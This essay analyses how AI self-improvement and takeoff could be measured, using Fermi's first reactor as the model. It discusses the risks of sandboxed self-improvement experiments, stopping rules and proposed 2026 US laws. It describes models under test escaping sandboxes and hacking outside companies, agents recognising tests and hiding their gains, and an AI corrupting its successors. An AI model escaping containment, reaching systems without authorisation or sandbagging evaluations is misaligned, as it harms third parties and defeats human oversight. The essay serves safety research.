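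The objection that takeoff lies outside all data also holds only to a degree. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, an online post written nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, points to scaling laws, formulas for how a model's performance improves with computing power and data. Their coefficients have stayed nearly constant while models grew by orders of magnitude, so developers can predict a large model's performance from that of small ones. The post suggests that if self-improvement turned out to be as regular, researchers could measure its returns in small, harmless models and use them to predict the returns in stronger models.

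Scaling laws mostly predict a model's average error on text or similar data. To predict takeoff, we need to know how much a better model adds to research, and Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence about that.

### The first nuclear reactor

Physicists have done something very similar to what the post proposes. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor, a "pile" of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, every chain of splitting atoms dies out, and if it is above 1, the neutrons multiply.

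Neutrons also escape through the surface of a pile. A small pile has a lot of surface for its volume, so it may fail to sustain a reaction only because it is small. Fermi's group built a series of such piles, put a neutron source at the bottom of each, and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell towards the top. From this they calculated k for an infinitely large pile of the same materials, from which no neutrons could escape.

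Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official wartime history, gives k for the three main arrangements in the final pile as 1.07 for the one with uranium metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for the two with uranium oxide. The small piles couldn't sustain a reaction, but the measurements implied that a large enough one could, and Fermi could calculate how large. According to Argonne National Laboratory, Arthur Compton, who recruited him for the project, remembered him deriving the equation for the critical size at a blackboard.

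The growing pile allowed a second forecast. Even below the threshold, each stray neutron starts a short chain. It leads to k neutrons on average, those lead to k² more, and so on, for a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.9, the total is 10, and if k is 0.99, it is 100. The neutron count therefore rises steeply as the pile approaches the threshold, which would make it hard to extrapolate, but its reciprocal falls smoothly towards zero. If the counts after four successive layers are 20, 25, 33 and 50, their reciprocals are 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, so the pile should reach the threshold two layers later.

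Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled in an account at the Nuclear Museum that the group had used data from previous nights to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. He had agreed with Fermi to stop at that layer and go home. Anderson remembered it as the 51st, but Yudkowsky writes that Fermi's calculation put the threshold between the 56th and 57th, which fits better with the Nuclear Museum's count of 57 layers in the finished pile.

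On 2 December an assistant pulled the last control rod out of the pile a little at a time. The rod absorbed neutrons, so k rose with each pull, and each time the neutron count climbed and levelled off. Before the final twelve-inch pull, Fermi announced that this time the count would not level off. It then doubled every two minutes until he had the reaction shut down 28 minutes later. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, officials in Washington were already negotiating with DuPont by then for a $350 million plant based on the same principles.

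### Measuring the AI loop in the same way

The strength of the self-improvement loop, which Cunningham and colleagues write as r × s × u, also has a threshold at 1, and we can estimate it while it is still below 1. By their figures, it is 0.59. It differs somewhat from k, because a pile with k at exactly 1 keeps a constant number of neutrons, while an AI loop with a strength of exactly 1 produces steady exponential progress.

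The two match if we put growth rates in the place of neutrons. Suppose that a company keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate, and that its algorithms would double in efficiency once a year if better AI did nothing for research. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, that doubling raises research effort enough to produce another half a doubling, which produces another quarter, and so on. The company ends up with two doublings a year. In general, if g₀ is the growth rate without feedback and F is the strength of the loop, the growth rate g with feedback satisfies

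g = g₀ + F × g

and therefore

g = g₀/(1 − F)

This formula also describes the effect of stray neutrons in the pile. At a loop strength of 0.59, AI makes algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At 0.8 progress is 5 times as fast, and at 0.9 it is 10 times as fast. AI could therefore speed up research greatly while the loop was still below the threshold. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would slow down, just as the reaction in the pile would have died out without stray neutrons.

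In principle, researchers could track the reciprocal of the growth rate from one generation of AI to the next and see whether it was approaching zero. But Fermi could wait for the neutron count to level off, and an AI company can't wait for its growth rate to do the same. Suppose staff, chips and other outside inputs triple every year, and the strength of the loop jumps from 0 to 0.5. The growth rate is 1.5 times its original value after one year and 1.8 times after two, and it eventually levels off at twice the original. By then the company will have replaced its AI more than once, and the strength of the loop will have changed again.

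One of the main weaknesses of the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is that the AI loop changes what drives it, whereas a neutron released at the end of a run is no better at splitting uranium than one released at the beginning. Each of the loop's three links is an elasticity, or something like one, estimated for AI at a particular level. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain in research effort from each point of capability is probably rising, so a loop at 0.59 could pass 1 a few models later. It could also weaken as ideas get harder to find. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* says in a footnote that the returns probably vary with the level of intelligence.

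Fermi also had a tested theory of how a pile's size affects the reaction, and AI researchers have no equivalent. Without it, he might have concluded from the small piles that uranium and graphite can't sustain a reaction. Today's self-editing agents have a frozen base model, short tasks and a small budget. Some of these limits might disappear at the scale of a whole company, as neutron leakage shrank in the large pile. Others might get worse, because a new frontier model takes months to train and test. We have no equation for calculating how much to correct for each limit, so when a small loop runs out of improvements, we learn little about whether a large one would.

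Even an accurate value of k didn't determine the speed of the reaction. The pile's k was 1.0006, but about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of fragments of split atoms. Without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than the late neutrons arrived. If all the neutrons had come out at once with k still 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth of those 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi knew this because he understood what happened inside the atoms, and nobody could have learned it by extending the curve of the neutron count.

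Training runs and human review may be slowing AI progress in a similar way. A company that found a way around them might speed up its self-improvement loop a lot without making it much stronger, which is another reason to measure generation time separately.

Finally, Yudkowsky stresses that a capable AI would look for ways around a bottleneck, as a sensible business does when one of its inputs runs short, whereas a heap of uranium does not look for ways around a control rod. Researchers might therefore measure a bottleneck correctly in a weak agent and then find that a stronger one avoids it.

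### "One hour earlier"

Yudkowsky has also used the reactor to argue against a gradual takeoff. Christiano expects that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already transform the world. In their debate, Yudkowsky asks whether there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one, and answers, "Yes, one hour earlier." That earlier pile produced hardly any power. A predecessor can contain 95 percent of the technology and have far less than 10 percent of the effect.

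Yudkowsky is right that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effects, but whether AI works like this is a separate question. The pile had been almost critical only moments before because a person can pull out a rod in seconds. A new frontier model takes months to develop, and in the meantime the developer sells the existing model and uses it for research. A loop below the threshold can also speed up research a great deal, as the formula above shows.

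The abruptness didn't surprise Fermi either, because he was measuring the neutrons. Someone who waited for the pile to produce useful power would have had no warning. If Yudkowsky is right that takeoff will be sudden, economic growth is the wrong thing to watch, and the case for measuring the self-improvement loop itself is stronger.

In his scenario, an AI that could almost hide its actions from its operators might do nothing suspicious until it could hide them completely. Tests of such an AI would measure only the behavior it chose to show, a problem that no physicist had to face.

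### What would make a forecast credible

Fermi predicted how the count would change before it did. Takeoff models mostly have to fit past growth, which is much easier. Parker suggests asking how likely a simulation would be to give the same result if the hypothesis behind it were false. She complains that much of what passes for evaluation is "little more than side-by-side comparison" of output and data.

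The three growth curves described earlier are hard to tell apart after one year but far apart after three. Forecasters should therefore pick a measurement for which the rival models give different values, and publish their prediction in advance.

The forecast should also state its conditions. "If research compute grows fourfold and staff doubles, efficiency will double again in five to seven months" can be proved wrong. Without the conditions on compute and staff, the forecaster can always blame a miss on a change in spending.

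*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* makes a prediction in roughly the right form. It predicts with 65 percent confidence that a language model which repeatedly trains on its own output will generally gain less each time. Lee and colleagues ran two training cycles and found a larger gain in the second, but two cycles are too few to refute the prediction.

Independent methods should also agree. The two estimates of how much each point of capability adds to research effort, one from engineers' reports and one from the trade-off between a better AI and more copies of it, use quite different data, so agreement between them would be some evidence for both. At present they disagree. Two simulations that take their returns to research from the same list of estimates aren't independent, even if rival teams wrote them. An AI company could add a third method by withdrawing its newest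 model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their progress with the other teams' progress.

The most direct test of these methods is whether small experiments can forecast larger ones. Researchers could take four base models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before. At each size, they would let an agent improve itself, then compare how well the old and new versions improve the same third agent. Suppose the new version's edits are 2 percent better than the old one's at the smallest size, 4 percent at the next and 6 percent at the third. The researchers would publish a forecast of 8 percent for the largest model before testing it. A result near 8 percent would be a reason to trust the method for another tenfold increase in compute, while a result of 20 percent would mean that something changes with scale.

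Such a test would need far more runs than Srikanth and colleagues' inconclusive ignition test.

It would also have to take small enough steps. By the end, Fermi's group was extrapolating over one more layer of bricks, and then over a few more inches of rod. A tenfold increase in training compute is a much bigger step, and the loop could pass the threshold partway through even if every earlier forecast had been right.

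## The objection that a sandboxed experiment is still development

That series of tests would leave the researchers with four self-improving agents, the largest of which might do AI research better than anything they had before. A critic could fairly say that the tests were AI development, even though the researchers called them measurement.

The objection can be about risk or about knowledge. The argument about risk is that an AI is a program, and any program that faithfully simulates a self-improving program is itself self-improving. The experiment is therefore monitored AI development, and anything that can go wrong in development can also go wrong in the experiment. The argument about knowledge is that monitored development can teach us only what we would learn anyway by monitoring the companies that develop AI.

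The argument about risk leads to a dilemma between fidelity and safety:

1. An experiment either includes whatever would drive a takeoff or leaves it out.
2. If the experiment includes it, it could set off the takeoff that it was meant to replace.
3. If the experiment leaves it out, the results may not apply to a real takeoff.

### Which methods the dilemma covers

If a simulation contains a working AI, that AI is real, just as a simulated chess program really plays chess. Simulating a storm is different, because it doesn't make anyone wet.

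Equations and toy programs don't contain a self-improving AI. When the variable A reaches infinity in an equation, nothing becomes more intelligent, and niplav's program could run for a year without producing anything that can think. These methods avoid the risk completely, but they face the problem in the third step of the dilemma.

The objection is literally true of experiments in which agents edit their own scaffolds. In an eight-day run, Weco developed a research agent that beat the company's human-built agent at programming contests. But fixing a typo in an agent's code is also development. The danger of such an experiment depends on what the base model can do and what the agent can access, not on whether the experiment counts as development.

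The objection is strongest against loops that retrain the base model, such as MASS. Each cycle starts from a more capable model, and the gains are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. These loops also introduce the danger, mentioned by Ord, that one AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

Even for such loops, the dilemma wrongly treats fidelity as all or nothing. Fermi could measure k using small piles made of the same materials as the large one. An AI experiment could likewise measure whether a new agent edits better than the old one while both are far too weak to be dangerous. Measurement is harder to separate from danger here than it was with uranium, because the skill being measured, AI research, would also help make an agent hard to contain.

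### Would watching a company teach us as much?

By monitoring Anthropic, METR could establish that progress had sped up, but it could only make a best guess at how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

An experimenter can make comparisons that a developer has no reason to make. Three of the six runs in Weco's ignition test used the older, human-built editor. A company that only wanted the best agent would have done all six with the editor it thought was better. Experimenters can also hold compute fixed, repeat a run that has already succeeded, or stop one that is still improving.

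The argument about knowledge therefore fails as an objection to experiments in general, though it applies to some that people have run. The main AIDE² run was a search for a better agent, and much of what we learned from it about slowing gains would have been in any careful developer's records. When existing records could answer a question, asking for them is better than starting another loop because it adds no risk.

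A critic can consistently object that a small loop may be too unlike a takeoff to teach us anything and that it may be dangerous because it could become one. The critic's complaint is that we don't know which is true of a given loop.

### Baby AGIs and a minefield

People were arguing about this before anyone had such agents. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, debated whether researchers should work out how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe before they work out how to build it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety, thought they should. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, thought they couldn't, for the following reasons:

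1. Intelligence is the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient.
2. An adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from its experience, so its designers can't fix its later goals by choosing its first ones.
3. Making an AGI safe is therefore mainly a matter of educating it.
4. Nobody can prove a theory of education in advance. Researchers will learn most of it by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn to bring up children.

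Wang added that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would also want vigorous research into making bird flu deadlier to people, though he said he wasn't comparing the two fields broadly. He also pointed to safety problems that researchers can work on without an AGI, such as finding out what humans want.

One reader thought the flu comparison was unfair because virologists know enough about flu to tell which experiments are dangerous. The reader suggested a better comparison would be shouting at Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892 to stop the first research on viruses until he knew it was safe.

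Wang has a point that some facts about a developing system can be learned only by studying one. But his second step weakens his fourth, because if an AGI's goals keep changing with experience, a baby AGI's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the adult will behave. Wang accepted that no AGI could be guaranteed safe, and some readers took that as a reason not to build one.

Readers commenting on the dialogue debated whether anyone could test a self-improving AI safely. One warned that a test run could become an unintended deployment. Another replied that test environments exist to prevent this, and that people clever enough to build an advanced mind could also build something to restrain it. The first reader predicted that after a thousand failed experiments the precautions would seem unnecessary, and someone on the team would turn off the firewall to use Facebook.

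A third commenter suggested analysing a program before running it. If the analysis showed that the program would need at least 35 minutes on a particular computer to surpass a human, researchers could safely run it for 30 minutes.

The reader who predicted human error replied that people who live equally long achieve very different things. Half an hour might be too short for the average self-improving program but long enough for an exceptional one, a "Michelangelo", and nobody knows in advance how common those are. Learning also comes in jumps, so an estimate that assumes smooth progress could be misleading. This reader would run the program for a minute at most and then study the results, which works only while the program is less intelligent than the people studying it.

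The commenter who had proposed the time limit agreed that an estimate for the average program wasn't good enough, but thought the ignorance was an engineering problem that research could reduce. The other commenter replied that researchers would first have to learn what self-improvement is and how to measure it. In most fields they could start by measuring and work out a theory later. This second commenter argued against doing that here, because humanity is already in danger by the time there is a self-improving process to measure.

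This reply works well against a limit of 30 minutes based on an estimate of 35, because such a precise estimate requires knowing how fast the program improves, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. It works less well against a rough limit, because someone who knows only that a program would need between an hour and a century can still run it for a minute.

The commenter who suggested the time limit also proposed starting with programs about as capable as a chimpanzee or a dog. If the danger starts only at the human level, researchers could safely test their theories on these programs. Today's experimenters do something similar when they use weak models. But AI abilities are very uneven. A model that plans worse than a child may write code better than most adults, so no one can determine from a test whether a model is "dog-level".

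### Making the experiment smaller

Experimenters can reduce the risk by freezing the base model's weights, capping compute, setting a rule for when to stop, or using a weak model.

An agent can still improve when its base model's weights are frozen. On the programming contests, a small Google model with a good scaffold outperformed a much more expensive Claude model with a worse one. Freezing the weights also protects only against dangers that arise from retraining, so if the base model can already break into other computers, it will still be able to.

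A cap on compute restrains an agent least when its self-improvement is explosive, which is when restraint matters most. Suppose the first round of self-improvement uses 100 chip-hours and the cap is 200. If every round uses the same amount, the agent gets two rounds. If each round makes the agent twice as efficient, the rounds use 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the total never reaches 200. Even if every round needs at least one chip-hour, the agent gets eight rounds. Limiting the number of rounds as well, with a person approving each one, solves this problem.

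A stopping rule works only if the agent can't go from below the stopping point to a dangerous capability in one round. Suppose an agent becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, and researchers stop as soon as a round takes it to 50 or more. If no round can more than double its capability, they will always stop in time, because an agent below 50 can't reach 100 in one round. But in one of niplav's landscapes, a single jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. To be safe from jumps of that size, the researchers would have to stop at about 6.

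One purpose of the experiment is to find out how large a jump can be, so the minefield argument applies here too. Researchers can stop far below the level they consider dangerous, but then they learn less.

Stopping in time also requires the people watching the experiment to recognise danger. In the 2012 comments, the reader who wrote about the minefield imagined monkeys holding a man captive in a cave so that he could make things for them. The monkeys threaten him whenever he goes near the entrance, but they see nothing wrong when he sits quietly at the back, building a machine gun from parts they have brought him.

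The best protection is a model too weak to do serious harm even if it got out, because then safety doesn't depend on the sandbox. Researchers still have to show that the model is that weak, and check again as it improves. They also have to accept the third step of the dilemma, since a weak model may not behave as a strong one would. Not all researchers accept that limitation. Ren and colleagues, for example, ran ELITE's loop with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of the time.

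### What happened in 2026

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists cases in which models under test reached outside systems:

- In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other publicly available services.
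- Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments run by other companies, and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.
- Meta acknowledged that a mistake in setting up a test had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had hacked another company.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited these incidents to argue for a ban on superintelligence, so it had a reason to choose alarming cases, but the companies themselves had disclosed or acknowledged the incidents.

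These were tests of what existing models could do, not experiments in self-improvement. That is more worrying for anyone who relies on a sandbox, because the models didn't need to improve themselves to reach real systems. The incident at Meta is also close to what the reader in 2012 predicted. No model had to outwit anyone to get online, because a person had left access open.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has published the number of tests that went as planned and some failures may have gone unnoticed. But a self-improvement loop that makes 100 edits and tries each new version on 50 tasks uses its sandbox 5,000 times. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the agent a way out, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 39 percent. In practice, one wrong setting could affect every run, and an agent might never notice a gap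 or try to use it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training and testing that summer. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. (Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.)

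So companies can stop, even when stopping costs them money. But the summer's pauses came after models had reached other people's computers. A stopping rule for a self-improvement experiment would have to stop the experiment before that happens, and a company that decides case by case is always free to continue.

### When the agent recognises the test

Even a perfect sandbox could produce misleading results if the agent knows it is in one. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the companion website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses one proposal for preventing this. Developers would train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times, hoping that when the AI finally reaches the real world, it will suspect another simulation and behave.

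The page argues that this wouldn't fool a highly intelligent AI. The real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. It also reacts in ways that developers couldn't fake. If a superhuman AI made a clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow over the next day. Developers could invent that many trades only if the trades were stupid.

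Much weaker systems can already recognise some tests. The page cites METR's finding that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes reasoned about being tested and even changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. The finding doesn't establish how often this happens, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. A self-improvement experiment might be especially easy to recognise because it has a fixed budget, a scoring program and a long series of similar tasks.

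For a study of takeoff, the worst case is an agent that gets better at recognising tests as it gets better at everything else. Suppose the true gain per round rises from 4 percent to 6 and then 8, but the agent recognises the test and hides its entire gain in none of the first round's runs, half of the second's and three-quarters of the third's. The researchers would measure average gains of 4, 3 and 2 percent, and would report that self-improvement was slowing when it was accelerating.

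There is no sign in the experiments described earlier that the agents held back in this way. Researchers could check for it by giving an agent the same job twice, once as an obvious test and once presented as ordinary work, and comparing the results. This check is more reliable with weak agents because they are less likely to realize that the ordinary work is also a test, which is another reason to start with them.

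### Who else learns from the results

However well the sandbox works, publishing the experiment lets other developers use its method. ELITE's search took five hours and cost about $8, so a rival who knew the method could easily repeat it. A result that put the loop close to the threshold might also attract investors. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report partly for fear of helping rivals.

How much a paper speeds up the field depends on who reads it. The leading companies already have far more data than any small published experiment provides, so they may learn little from it. Their smaller competitors could learn more, but so could regulators, who have no experiments of their own.

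One compromise is to publish how much each round improved the agent and how the researchers measured it, but to keep the most useful edits private. Outsiders may then be unable to check the results, as happened with the most important estimate in METR's report.

### How proposed laws would treat contained research

Ord lists several possible limits on RSI, including careful monitoring, human control, a cap on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses at particular capability levels, and bans on certain approaches. American politicians proposed versions of most of these in 2026, and the effect on contained experiments would vary widely from one proposal to another.

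Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act contains the most direct ban. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement by AI models and forbid models from changing their central goals, containment or off switches on their own. Both bans would apply until the federal government has safeguards in place and an agency has approved the work. The agency would also set standards for sandboxed test environments, so the bill appears to leave room for approved experiments.

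Much would depend on the bill's wording, which Stan had not seen. In AIDE² the base model never changes, so a strict reader could say that no model improves itself. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". If that phrase ended up in the law, someone might try to make an experiment legal by having a person click "approve" after every round. This could be a real safeguard if the person studied each edit, but it would otherwise be a formality.

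The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses a compute threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department had set safety rules.

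By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that the model reads. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one in MASS, would reach the threshold after training on about 62 trillion tokens. Experiments on small models could therefore stay below the threshold, but another part of the bill might still restrict them because it would cover systems that could help to create superintelligence.

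It is less clear whether the bill would ban an experiment that edits only the scaffold of a frontier model. If "modify" refers only to the weights, the experiment would be legal, although its agent might be far more dangerous than a small model that retrains itself. If it also covers the scaffold, rewriting a prompt could be a crime. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

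Two other bills cover halting AI systems or their development rather than self-improvement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most small experiments would probably never pose such a risk, and if one did, it might be too late to intervene by the time the risk was imminent.

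Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. In Ord's analysis, a minimum generation time of this kind rules out a singularity. The wait would allow at most six rounds of development a year at 60 days, or four at 90, but it wouldn't limit how much each round adds. If every round doubled capability, six rounds would multiply it by 64 in a year and four rounds by 16.

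Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the waiting periods in Amodei's proposals "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Common Dreams also reports an argument by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project that judging models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Official approval might then only make dangerous development look safe. The proposals also include independent safety testing and let the government block models, but how well these measures work depends on how good the tests are.

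The waiting period would be a good time to test whether the new model is better than the old one at improving other agents. But a broadly written rule could forbid that test because it uses the new model for AI research. An exemption would have to limit the test's size, specify who supervises it, and require the company to delete the improved agents afterwards. Otherwise a company could carry out another round of development during the wait and call it a test.
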